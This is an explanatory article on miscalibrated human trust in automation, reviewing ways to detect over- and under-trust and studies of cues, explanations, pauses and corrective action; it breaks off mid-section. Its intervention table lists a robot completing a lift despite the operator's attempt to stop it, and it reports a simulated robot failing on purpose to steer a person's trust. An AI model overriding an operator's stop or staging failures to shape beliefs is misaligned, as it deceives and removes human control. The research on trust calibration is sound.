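# When an operator trusts automation too much or too little: inform the operator or change the automation?

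## What is miscalibrated trust, and what can a system do about it?

In supervisory control, an automated system carries out a task while a person, the operator, watches it and can accept, override or stop what it does. Pilots supervise autopilots, drivers supervise cars that steer and brake for themselves, and programmers supervise AI agents that write and run code. The arrangement works if the operator steps in when the automation is about to fail and otherwise leaves it alone. Operators sometimes fail to step in when they should, or step in when they shouldn't. A common reason is miscalibrated trust, a mismatch between how much the operator trusts the automation and how well it performs. A system that detects the mismatch can inform the operator, change its own behaviour, or do both.

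*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, gives examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

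### A robot that clears a table

In a laboratory task from *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), people supervised a robot arm, on video or in person, as it cleared three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm moved towards an object, the person either stayed put or stepped in and picked the object up. The points at stake in each decision depended on the object and the outcome. The last column of the table below follows from the other three.

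| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in | Staying put pays if the robot succeeds more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0% of the time |
| Can of fish | +2 | −4 | 0 | 67% of the time |
| Wine glass | +3 | −9 | 0 | 75% of the time |

Let *p* be the probability that the robot succeeds with the glass. Staying put earns 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, or 12*p* − 9, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds 0.75. In one of the team's studies, the robot could handle every object, yet inexperienced participants stopped it at the glass because they feared it would break. Under this scoring, each such intervention forfeits three points. Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that fails with the glass nine times in ten. There, staying put loses 7.8 points on average, so stepping in is correct. An observer who saw only the person's hand reaching for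 the glass could not tell whether stepping in was the right choice.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The idea of matching trust to performance goes back to Muir, who in 1987 modelled how people come to trust computerised decision aids. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) quotes Muir's central requirement that supervisors learn to set their trust to match the machine's trustworthiness, and then use the machine accordingly.

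Ten years later Parasuraman and Riley classified what people do with automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. False alarms commonly cause disuse. They often occur because designers balance false alarms against missed events without considering how rare the event is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and sounds wrongly in 1% of normal checks. If one check in 1,000 involves a fault, then 100,000 checks produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. An operator who doubts this alarm has judged it accurately, but whether to ignore it depends on how much harm a missed fault would do.

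Lee and See explicitly separate trust from reliance. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the observable behaviour of following the automation or leaving it in control. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may distrust it but use it anyway because they lack confidence in their own manual control. Later authors vary the wording, and *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust. In what follows, trust means the operator's belief that the automation will help reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain.

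Calibration is how closely that belief matches what the automation can do. Over-trust exceeds the automation's capability and under-trust falls short of it. But a single overall level of trust is rarely enough. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is how closely trust follows particular functions and moments. Someone who trusts the table-clearing robot moderately with every object may be right on average but wrong about both the bottles and the glass. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to drivers. A driver who has seen a car hold its lane only on wide motorway curves is still inexperienced, however many kilometres they have covered, and their trust may fit only that situation.

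Miscalibration does not reliably correct itself. Operators who distrust a controller tend not to use it, so they see little evidence that could change their minds. Operators who trust a system highly may check it less often and miss occasional faults. The University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams* describes how over-trust also leaves a machine unattended for too long, while under-trust takes up supervision time that other tasks need.

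### Why high reliance is not the same as over-trust

An operator who never intervenes is behaving correctly if the robot is very good. If the robot lifts the wine glass successfully 95% of the time and breaks it the other 5%, not intervening earns 2.4 points on average. Lee and See point out more generally that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though it will sometimes lead to a wrong outcome.

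Reliance errors are usually counted by outcome, which doesn't by itself show that trust was miscalibrated. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) looks at cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's. It counts switching to a wrong AI answer as over-reliance and refusing a correct one as under-reliance, and calls both inappropriate reliance. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. This is what one would expect if trusting doctors accept more advice of every kind. But the count can also include reasonable decisions. If someone with no better information accepts advice that is right 85% of the time, that is a sensible choice, yet the other 15% of cases are counted as over-reliance. To show over-trust, an investigator needs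 to know how good the advice was in that kind of case. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) likewise holds that assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of the system's performance, since badly calibrated trust can also produce high reliance.

Anthropic examined millions of interactions to see how much independence people give its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt more when something looks unusual, though The Decoder describes that increase as small. This pattern looks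 more like a change in how people supervise than like complacency. However, the figures do not show whether people interrupted at the right moments, so they do not establish that users' trust is well calibrated.

For the same reason, simply raising trust is the wrong goal. More trust helps the person who keeps stopping a capable robot but harms the person who leaves a clumsy one alone with the glass. Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and Walker and colleagues complain that some researchers still try to maximise trust regardless of the technology. In Chen and colleagues' simulation of the unreliable robot, a strategy that maximised trust earned fewer points than one that maximised performance.

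### The available interventions

Designers can do a lot to calibrate trust before anyone uses a system, through training and through simpler, more understandable automation. Once the task is under way, two kinds of intervention remain: feedback, which changes what the operator knows or attends to, and corrective action, which changes what the automation does. The table below gives examples of each for the table-clearing robot.

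| Intervention | Kind | If the operator trusts too much | If the operator trusts too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust calibration cue | Feedback | A message prompts the operator to reconsider staying put | A message prompts the operator to reconsider stepping in |
| Confidence value | Feedback | The display gives a low chance of lifting the glass safely | The display gives a high chance |
| Explanation | Feedback | The display lists reasons why the grip may fail | The display lists reasons why the grip should hold |
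| Warning | Feedback | A tone signals that the glass is slipping | Little use, since a warning adds caution |
| Reordering tasks | Corrective action | The robot goes to the glass early, while the operator is still wary | The robot clears the bottles first and the glass last |
| Asking for help | Corrective action | The robot stops and requests that the operator lift the glass | The robot requests approval of its grip, then continues |
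| Acting more cautiously | Corrective action | The arm slows down, which leaves time to step in | The arm slows down, which gives less cause for alarm |
| Changing the level of automation | Corrective action | The robot hands the fragile objects back to the operator | The robot proposes each move and the operator approves it |
| Taking control | Corrective action | A safety function halts the arm without a command | The robot completes the lift despite the operator's attempt to stop it |

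The feedback rows cover more than their short names suggest. Cancro and colleagues sort the information a system can supply into seven kinds, including similar past cases, the inputs that most influenced a decision, and the change in input that would have reversed it. They also show that researchers use the word "confidence" for different things. In one experiment it meant the system's past success rate, and in another it meant how closely the present case resembled the training data. The difference matters because an operator cannot tell from a 99% success rate in testing whether the present case is among the 1% that go wrong, and a high confidence value means little if the case is unlike anything in the training data.

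Some interventions have features of both kinds. Srinivasan and Thomason tested a forced pause. When a user's trust was high, the interface showed the AI's recommendation, asked the user to consider it carefully, and blocked a final answer for ten seconds. The pause changed the interaction to make the user think again, but it added no new evidence and left the recommendation unchanged. It belongs with feedback because it can succeed only if the user reconsiders, and because the user still makes the decision. However, it does take away the user's choice of when to answer.

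In the reverse case, the automation's action works through its effect on the operator. Chen and colleagues' robot arm, which could not speak, moved the bottles first so that people would trust it by the time it reached the glass. When the glass was likely to break and the person seemed too trusting, the simulated robot failed with the bottles on purpose so that the person would step in later. Lee and See describe a flight simulation that handed an engine-monitoring task back to participants for ten minutes, which made them better at noticing automation failures afterwards. All three count as corrective action here because the automation's behaviour changes, even though much of the benefit comes from what the operator then believes or notices.

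### What each kind of intervention costs

Feedback leaves authority with the operator, who may know something that the system does not. A person who sees a low confidence value for the glass can let the arm carry on because they know the glass is plastic. But feedback requires time and attention. The operator has to notice the message, understand it and reach the table before the gripper closes, and Lee and See point out that the amount of information must suit the time available for the decision. The operator may also understand the message but not act on it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

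Corrective action works without a response from the operator. If the robot halts short of the glass, it avoids the nine-point loss even when the operator is looking the other way. For emergencies, Lee and See recommend giving automation final authority over some time-critical decisions. But the automation can be wrong, and halting a lift that would have succeeded forfeits three points. An unexplained stop may also surprise an operator who was about to act, or annoy one who had judged the situation correctly.

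The options also depend on whether the operator trusts the automation too much or too little. The automation can often respond to over-trust by doing less, for example by slowing down or handing over control. Its most forceful response to under-trust is to keep moving while a person tries to stop it, perhaps with a hand already near the glass. Starting with the bottles avoids that confrontation, but it takes time and requires low-risk work to be available.

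Both kinds of intervention depend on estimates of the operator's trust and the automation's chance of success. A system usually needs better evidence to act than to warn, unless the action is as mild as a slower approach, because a needless takeover immediately changes the outcome, while a needless message wastes a few seconds. Many needless messages, however, recreate the false-alarm problem that Parasuraman and Riley described.

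## How can a system tell that an operator trusts it too much or too little?

To detect over-trust or under-trust, a system must estimate both how much the operator trusts it and how likely it is to succeed at the task. An error in either estimate can trigger the wrong intervention. Suppose the table-clearing robot lifts the wine glass safely 60% of the time, but the operator thinks it does so 80% of the time. The operator trusts the robot too much, and leaving it alone loses 1.8 points on average. But if the robot bases its estimate on its record with water bottles, it may put its success rate at 95%. It would then conclude that the operator trusts it too little and encourage the operator to leave it alone.

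*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) tested a chatbot that helped 15 people with hiring, financial and legal tasks. Software scored the user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness from 0 to 1, and flagged a mismatch when the scores differed by more than 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task. The chatbot's starting score was 0.925, the underlying model's result on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. Users' starting scores came from a questionnaire and averaged 0.658. The software therefore classed all 15 sessions as "under-trust" from the start. It was designed to respond to under-trust by telling users that they could rely on the system, although a general exam result is a poor measure of how well a chatbot classifies legal evidence.

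The scores also caused problems later in the sessions. The chatbot's score came from a hidden researcher who judged its behaviour, and the user's came mostly from whether they accepted its answers. Nobody had established that 0.7 meant the same thing on both scales. Ding and colleagues set the strictest threshold for legal tasks, where they judged the risk highest, yet legal tasks set off the fewest interventions because the gaps between the two scores happened to be smaller there. Timing also produced false readings. In one legal session the researcher planted a flaw, and the chatbot's score fell to 0.492 before the user had seen the answer. The user's score was still 0.876, so the software logged severe over-trust before the user had a chance to react. Their score dropped to 0.650 once they rated the answer.

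Ding and colleagues recommend starting from evidence about the kind of task at hand, or leaving the diagnosis undefined until enough evidence has accumulated.

### Signals of trust

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts measures of trust into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals. All of them are also affected by things besides trust.

| Signal | When the system receives it | What else can change it |
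|---|---|---|
| Self-report | When the operator answers a question | Memory, recent outcomes, wording |
| Acceptance or override | At each decision | Self-confidence, workload, risk |
| Response time | At each decision | Difficulty, fatigue, competing tasks |
| Gaze | Continuously | Screen layout, task demands |
| Heart, skin and brain signals | Continuously | Stress, arousal, mental effort |

Asking the operator is the most direct method, but it interrupts the work. Ratings given after a task can also miss rapid changes in trust and reflect how the task turned out, as *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* points out. People also don't always act on the trust they report. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes an experiment by Schmitt and colleagues in which people answered comprehension questions with help from a conversational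 bot. The participants' stated trust differed substantially from their behaviour, which the experimenters called the "trust reliance paradox".

A system can record when an operator accepts or overrides its output without asking the operator anything. However, two people can make the same choice with very different views of the automation, and *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that their behaviour alone cannot separate them. Recording how much an operator checks the output helps. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests tracking whether users of language models open the sources and ask follow-up questions, because high reliance with little checking may be a sign of over-reliance even when the usual measures look healthy. Response time is a weaker clue. People who distrust a system tend to respond more slowly to their other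 tasks, according to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, but a hard case can slow anyone down.

Eye tracking can continuously record when an operator checks the automation. In *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2024), ten people watched a simulated map of aircraft and other targets and accepted or rejected automated alerts. A classifier then used their eye movements to sort them into over-trust, under-trust and calibrated trust. Each person made 120 decisions but rated their trust only after every sixth, and a separate model estimated the values in between. The classifier therefore learned largely from estimated trust, so its success is limited evidence that eye movements reveal an operator's actual trust.

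Physiological sensors can also track trust from moment to moment. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, brain activity, eye movements and button clicks while 12 people reviewed an automated system's reports of troop movements in satellite data. Their model accounted for about 64% of the variation in reported trust on trials not used to fit it. They did not test it on new people, although most workplaces would need it to work for new operators. The equipment included a sensor cap and eye-tracking glasses, so the method is hard to use outside a laboratory.

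*Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports that facial images and skin conductance predicted trust better when recorded three to six seconds before a decision than in the last three seconds. If this holds in other tasks, a system could intervene before the operator decides. But physiological signals often reflect stress or arousal, and *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) cautions that no single signal is perfectly reliable.

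Trust also shifts with the situation. In the driving experiment *How Can I Trust You?*, average reported trust was 5.72 on a low-risk drive and 3.77 on a high-risk one. An estimate of trust made on a quiet road may therefore be out of date when the traffic becomes dangerous.

### Updating an estimate from the operator's choices

Bayes' rule gives a simple way to turn choices into a running estimate. Suppose trust is either high or low, with a prior probability of 0.5 for each. An operator with high trust accepts a recommendation with probability 0.9, and an operator with low trust accepts it with probability 0.4. These numbers are illustrative. After one acceptance, the probability of high trust is

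(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.45 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.69.

Each further acceptance multiplies the odds of high trust by 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25. Three acceptances in a row raise the probability of high trust to about 0.92, if trust stays constant and the choices are otherwise independent. A rejection changes the odds more, dividing them by six, so one rejection after three acceptances lowers the probability to about 0.65.

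The result depends heavily on the two acceptance probabilities. If the recommendations are so obviously right that a distrustful operator accepts 90% of them and a trusting one 95%, three acceptances raise the probability that the operator is trusting only from 0.5 to 0.54. The operator's self-confidence also matters. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, fitted a model to 340 people who played a game with optional automated assistance. The model, a form of POMDP, treats trust and self-confidence as hidden states. When self-confidence was high, people used the assistance about 89% of the time if their trust was high and about 10% if it was low. When self-confidence was low, they used it about half the time at either level of trust. A single acceptance would therefore raise the probability of high trust from 0.5 to about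 0.9 for a confident player, but would hardly change it for an unconfident one.

Even a reliable estimate of 0.92 for the probability of high trust would not prove over-trust, because high trust may be justified. The system must also consider its own reliability. High trust here means believing that the robot will succeed with the glass more than 75% of the time, the threshold above which the operator does better by staying put. The operator over-trusts the robot if they hold this belief while its true success rate is below 75%. If the system estimates a 20% chance that it is, and this is independent of the operator's trust, the probability of over-trust is 0.92 × 0.2, or about 0.18. If that chance is 70%, the probability of over-trust is about 0.64, although the operator's three acceptances are the same.

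### A test based on who would do the task better

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, avoid measuring trust directly. Their test suits tasks that either the operator or the automation can do, and it compares four probabilities of success:

- *A*, the automation's actual probability of success;
- *T*, the operator's estimate of *A*, which is their trust;
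- *M*, the operator's actual probability of success when working manually;
- *C*, the operator's estimate of *M*, which is their self-confidence.

Over-trust ordinarily means that the operator thinks the automation is better than it is (*T* > *A*), but *T* is hard to observe. Okamura and Yamada instead define over-trust as the operator thinking the automation is better at the task (*T* > *C*) when the operator is actually better (*M* > *A*). Under-trust is the operator thinking the automation is worse (*T* < *C*) when it is actually better (*M* < *A*). The system uses the operator's choice to judge whether *T* or *C* is larger, so it has to estimate only whether *M* or *A* is larger.

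| Operator's choice | Operator is better (*M* > *A*) | Automation is better (*M* < *A*) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the automation (taken to mean *T* > *C*) | Over-trust | No mismatch flagged |
| Works manually (taken to mean *T* < *C*) | No mismatch flagged | Under-trust |

They tried the test on people who inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, participants either used the drone's automatic inspection or examined the image themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in a storm. The software inferred over-trust only when a participant chose poorly at the current checkpoint and at least one of the previous two. It then showed a trust calibration cue.

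The test assumes that the system knows whether the operator would do better manually. The experimenters set the drone's reliability themselves but had to make an assumption about manual skill. They designed the images so that people would average more than 75%, and expected people to cope with fog better than the drone. The results supported this assumption, as manual inspections were 81% accurate in good weather and 86% in the storm. However, participants had chosen which inspections to do manually, and people who are good at spotting potholes may choose that more often. Okamura and Yamada dealt with this problem in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (2020) by having 32 other people do every inspection manually beforehand. Those people averaged 83% in good weather and 79% in bad, against 88% and 50% for the drone. Okamura and Yamada then applied the test to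 under-trust as well as over-trust.

A test based on average performance can still be wrong about an individual. Someone who spots only 45% of potholes correctly in fog is right to use a drone that spots 50%, but the test would flag them for over-trust. To address this, Okamura and Yamada propose collecting data on manual performance during practice, which would work best if the system kept a separate estimate for each operator.

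The test can also misidentify which belief is wrong. Suppose an operator would succeed 80% of the time but believes the figure is 50%, and thinks the drone would succeed 52% of the time when the real figure is 55%. The operator chooses the drone because they underestimate themselves, but the test classifies the choice as over-trust, even though they also slightly underestimate the drone. A prompt to reconsider might still improve the decision, but a message about the drone's weaknesses would not address the cause. Williams and colleagues found that unconfident people rely on automation about half the time, whatever their trust, which suggests that such cases may be common.

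People also use automation for reasons other than accuracy. Okamura and Yamada expected an automatic inspection to take ten seconds and a manual one to take fifteen, so a participant in a hurry might choose the drone without thinking it more accurate. They suggest multiplying *M* by a factor that falls below one when the operator has a reason to avoid manual work, such as another task to finish.

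### How accurate are current estimates?

Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether an AI assistant could infer a user's trust from their past interactions. In their intervention experiments, users had reported their trust after every question, which few real users would tolerate, so they tried five estimators that didn't need these reports. One used the AI's accuracy over the last five questions, and another compared the AI's overall accuracy with the user's. Two were running scores that rose with each correct answer and fell with each incorrect one, and one of these scores was weighted by the AI's stated confidence. The last was a regression model that predicted the change in trust after each question. The researchers fitted the estimators on 45 user sessions and tested them on 30 others.

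The estimates had correlations of 0.25 to 0.51 with reported trust. None was good at identifying when to intervene, which was when trust was below 5 or above 8 out of 10. The best F1 score was 0.50 for low trust and just under 0.50 for high trust. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of real cases that the detector catches. If those shares are equal, a score of 0.5 means that half the alerts are wrong and the detector misses half the real cases. The task was also favourable in one respect, because the assistant learned the right answer after each question. These scores cover only the detection of high and low trust. Detecting over-trust also requires the AI to estimate its own reliability, and any error in that estimate would add to the detector's error.

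Models that allow for more causes of behaviour do somewhat better, though the studies measure different things. The model by Williams and colleagues had an AUC of 0.69 for trust, which means it would rank a moment of high reported trust above a moment of low reported trust 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) found that a hidden state inferred by its model followed median self-reported trust after the researchers averaged both over three trials. That supports interpreting the hidden state as trust, but a match with the median does not show how accurately the model estimates one operator's trust at a given moment.

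In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) fitted a separate model to each driver in a simulator. Drivers switched the automation on and off as they wished, and occasionally rated their trust, perceived risk and workload while stopped at junctions. The method estimates a range in which the driver's state should lie, rather than a single value. For four drivers, every later rating was compatible with the estimated range, but for two others, only half were. Ratings are more easily compatible with a wide range, and for one of the four, the range covered 38% of all possible values. Predictions of whether a driver would be using the automation a minute later had an average AUC of 0.82.

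These results are encouraging for predicting reliance, but they do not show that the method can detect over-trust, because the automation in this experiment never failed. Jeevanandam and Jain also had to exclude three of their 20 participants because those three never switched modes during the part of the drive used to fit the model. The same problem would arise with a driver who leaves the automation on throughout, who may be the driver an over-trust detector most needs to assess.

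### What detection errors mean for the choice of intervention

At this level of accuracy, a system is likely to raise many false alarms. Suppose an operator over-trusts the automation in 100 of 1,000 decisions. A detector that catches 70 of those cases and wrongly flags 20% of the rest will produce 250 alerts, of which 180 are false. If each alert is a message that takes three seconds to read, the false ones waste nine minutes over the 1,000 decisions, and the operator can ignore them. If each alert stops the robot, every false one that interrupts a good lift of the glass loses three points.

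Mistaking under-trust for over-trust, or the reverse, is also easier to recover from when the system responds with a message. The drone experiments used "This choice might not be a good idea", which prompts the operator to reconsider whichever option they chose. An operator who was right can keep to the decision. A change of control has to shift control toward either the operator or the robot, and a robot that wrongly detects under-trust may continue a lift that the operator had good reason to stop.

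In the chatbot study, the gap between the two scores crossed the threshold on 103 of 144 steps, partly because the starting score was inflated. Messages sent that often are a nuisance, and users may learn to ignore them. Changing who has control at each crossing would have disrupted nearly three-quarters of the steps.

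## How well does informing the operator work?

A system can inform the operator all the time, or only when the operator's trust appears to be wrong. Fukuchi and Yamada's *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) describes a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which constant information helped. People who saw a decision aid's continually updated confidence calibrated their trust better than people who knew only its overall reliability.

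Constant information also has drawbacks. People sometimes pay less attention to a display that is always visible, and a robot that announces its confidence aloud before every action can become annoying. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, add that continually monitoring such information can increase the operator's workload. Okamura and Yamada proposed cues that appear only when needed partly because a well-timed cue might break a habit that keeps operators from seeing evidence against it.

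### Cues for over-trust in drone inspections

Okamura and Yamada tested this idea with their simulated drone. Participants had eight and a half minutes to inspect 22 checkpoints for potholes, and an indicator on the screen always showed how reliable the automatic inspection was. The weather was good for the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm began, the drone's reliability fell from 90% to 50%, and the indicator showed the drop.

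One group had only the indicator, and the other four also received a cue whenever the software detected over-trust. Depending on the group, the cue was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a written message that the choice might not be a good idea, or a cartoon drone with expressive eyes. Of the 194 participants, 78 steered the drone away from the route and ran out of time, so the results cover the remaining 116.

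| Cue | Participants | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (indicator only) | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |

All four groups with cues inspected significantly more checkpoints manually in the storm, but the group without cues did not, even though the indicator had dropped, the screen had darkened and thunder was playing. However, when Okamura and Yamada compared the groups during the storm, only the written message produced significantly more manual inspections than the indicator alone. The experiment therefore provides good evidence for the written message and weaker evidence for the other three cues.

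The wording may explain the difference. The written message was the only cue that referred to the participant's choice, while the others just signalled caution. The tone also had to be heard over the drone and the thunder. Okamura and Yamada suggest that a cue should be noticeable and point to what the operator could do next.

The evidence that cues improved performance is more mixed. The group with the written message was significantly better than the group without cues at distinguishing damaged roads from sound ones, with sensitivity scores of 0.92 and 0.38 (zero means guessing). But the five groups did not differ significantly in the share of correct results. Manual inspection was the better choice throughout the storm, so a participant who had simply become wary of the drone would do as well as one who understood when to use it. The analysis stops during the storm, so it does not show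 whether people went back to the drone once it was reliable again.

### Explanations and pauses that depend on trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tested feedback for both high and low trust. Each participant worked through 30 problems. Lay participants answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. For each problem, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, gave a final answer, learned which answer was correct, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its accuracy. On the science questions, one version was right 71% of the time and an overconfident version was right 64% of the time. Working alone, lay participants got 67% of the science questions right, and doctors got 74% of the diagnoses right.

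Without intervention, the doctors accepted wrong diagnoses more often when their trust was high and rejected correct ones more often when it was low. To correct for this, the researchers gave people a supporting explanation when their trust was below 5 and a counter-explanation when it was above 8. The language model GPT-4o wrote both kinds in advance. A supporting explanation was a three- or four-sentence argument for the AI's answer. A counter-explanation kept the same answer but included one or two reasons why it might be wrong.

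The researchers first tested each kind of explanation separately. One group never saw explanations, a second saw them whenever the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, and a third saw them only when a participant's trust crossed the threshold. Each group had 30 lay participants or 20 doctors. The table compares the third group with the first, and its ranges cover the doctors and both versions of the science task.

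| Explanation | Error it targeted | Total inappropriate reliance | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting, when trust was low | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Fell by 9–38% | Rose by 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation, when trust was high | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% | Fell by 19–36% | Rose by 8–20% |

The two headline results come from different experiments. Supporting explanations cut inappropriate reliance by 38% in one, and counter-explanations raised accuracy by 20% in the other. Both figures cover only decisions in which the person's trust was beyond the threshold and their first answer differed from the AI's. The improvements were generally smaller across all disagreements, and an explanation could do little when the person and the AI already agreed.

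The fall in total inappropriate reliance suggests that people became better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The total is the share of correct advice that people rejected plus the share of wrong advice that they accepted. If an explanation made people equally more willing to accept both kinds of advice, the first share would fall by as much as the second rose, and the total would stay the same.

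This is a little surprising, because GPT-4o was told to argue convincingly for the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Perhaps an argument for a wrong diagnosis fits the symptoms less well, and a careful reader notices. People who received a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time.

Explanations worked less well when people saw them at every disagreement. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. On the science questions with the well-calibrated AI, constant supporting explanations made people with low trust reject correct advice more often. Constant counter-explanations also left people with high trust in the overconfident AI worse off than people who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that constant supporting explanations expose people to so many misleading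 arguments that they stop trusting explanations. Both kinds still helped when the researchers used them in the same session but showed supporting explanations only when trust was low and counter-explanations only when it was high.

Slowing people down helped only with over-reliance. When trust was high, a ten-second pause after the recommendation reduced total inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, a ten-second delay before the recommendation, with a message that the AI was thinking, had little effect. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes interventions that provide information from those that make people think harder. That distinction may matter here because a delay may help people who trust too much find a mistake by looking again, but it doesn't give people who trust too little the reason they need to accept the advice.

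The researchers also ran the science task with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. For each question the model produced ten lines of reasoning, and its recommendation was the most common answer. When trust was low, people saw a line of reasoning that supported this answer. When trust was high, they saw one that led to the other answer, if there was one. Thirty people used this version, and 30 used the model without explanations.

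| Measure | No explanations | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected, low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Total inappropriate reliance, low or high trust | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Correct final decisions, low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

A total of 83.5% means people accepted correct advice only 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong advice. With explanations matched to trust, that gap grew to 31.8 points. People still made many mistakes, but they were considerably better at choosing which advice to follow.

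These results have two main limitations. The system relied on people's own trust ratings, which would rarely be available in practice. It also responded whenever trust crossed a high or low threshold, whether or not that trust was justified. In these experiments the AI was only about as accurate as the people using it, so a trust rating of 9 or 10 was probably too high. If the AI were much more accurate than its users, such a rating could be reasonable, and a counter-explanation might lead people to abandon correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the AI's trustworthiness.

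### Predicting whether a cue will help

A cue is worth showing only if it is likely to improve the operator's decision. Fukuchi and Yamada's Pred-RC method applies this principle. For each task, a model predicts how likely the operator is to use the AI with and without a cue. The software shows the cue if it is predicted to bring that likelihood closer to the AI's chance of success by more than a set amount.

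They tested the method on CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to tell people from bots. Participants either typed the characters themselves or left the image to an AI that read some styles much better than others. The cue was the AI's confidence for the current image. For one image, the model predicted that a participant would use the AI with a probability of 34.9% without the cue and 65.7% with it. The AI's estimated chance of success was 85.4%, so the cue would reduce the gap between the probability of use and the chance of success from 50.5 to 19.7 percentage points. The software showed the cue, and the participant correctly chose the AI.

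Fukuchi and Yamada trained the model on data from 151 people who had seen cues at random, then tested Pred-RC on 52 others. People's choices got worse as the number of cues fell when cues appeared at random, but the number made little difference when Pred-RC selected them. This suggests that a system can leave out many cues without making people's choices much worse. The study doesn't show that selected cues lead to better decisions than constant ones, and the people who saw random cues came from the earlier data collection, not from a group formed for this comparison.

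The method also ignores how well the person could do the task, as Fukuchi and Yamada point out. Participants were right on 84% of the images they typed themselves. If the AI has a 60% chance of reading an image correctly, the person should always type it themselves, but Pred-RC would try to bring their probability of using the AI close to 60%. At exactly 60%, they would succeed about 70% of the time, compared with 84% if they never used the AI.

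A simpler option is to show a cue when a change in the environment or the type of task should significantly affect the operator's trust. This does not require an estimate of the operator's trust, and the cue can appear before they make a mistake. Forsey-Smerek (2022), in *Situational Cueing for Trust Calibration in Automated Systems*, tested such cues with 64 participants in a simulated mission-operations setting. Participants generally found the cues helpful but not necessary. Problems with how the experiment ran prevented firm conclusions about whether the cues improved calibration.

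### Making the information more accurate

How well feedback works also depends on how accurately the system can estimate its own chance of success. Warmsley and colleagues tested this with two image classifiers that were both right about 80% of the time but differed in how well they could predict their own mistakes. One used the probability it assigned to its chosen label as its confidence. The other used a separate neural network, trained to predict whether the label was correct. The researchers call this machine self-assessment.

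Participants worked through 50 images with each classifier. Before they saw the classifier's label, they received feedback in the form of a message saying whether it needed help, and they had five seconds to decide whether to label the image themselves. If they did nothing, the classifier submitted its label.

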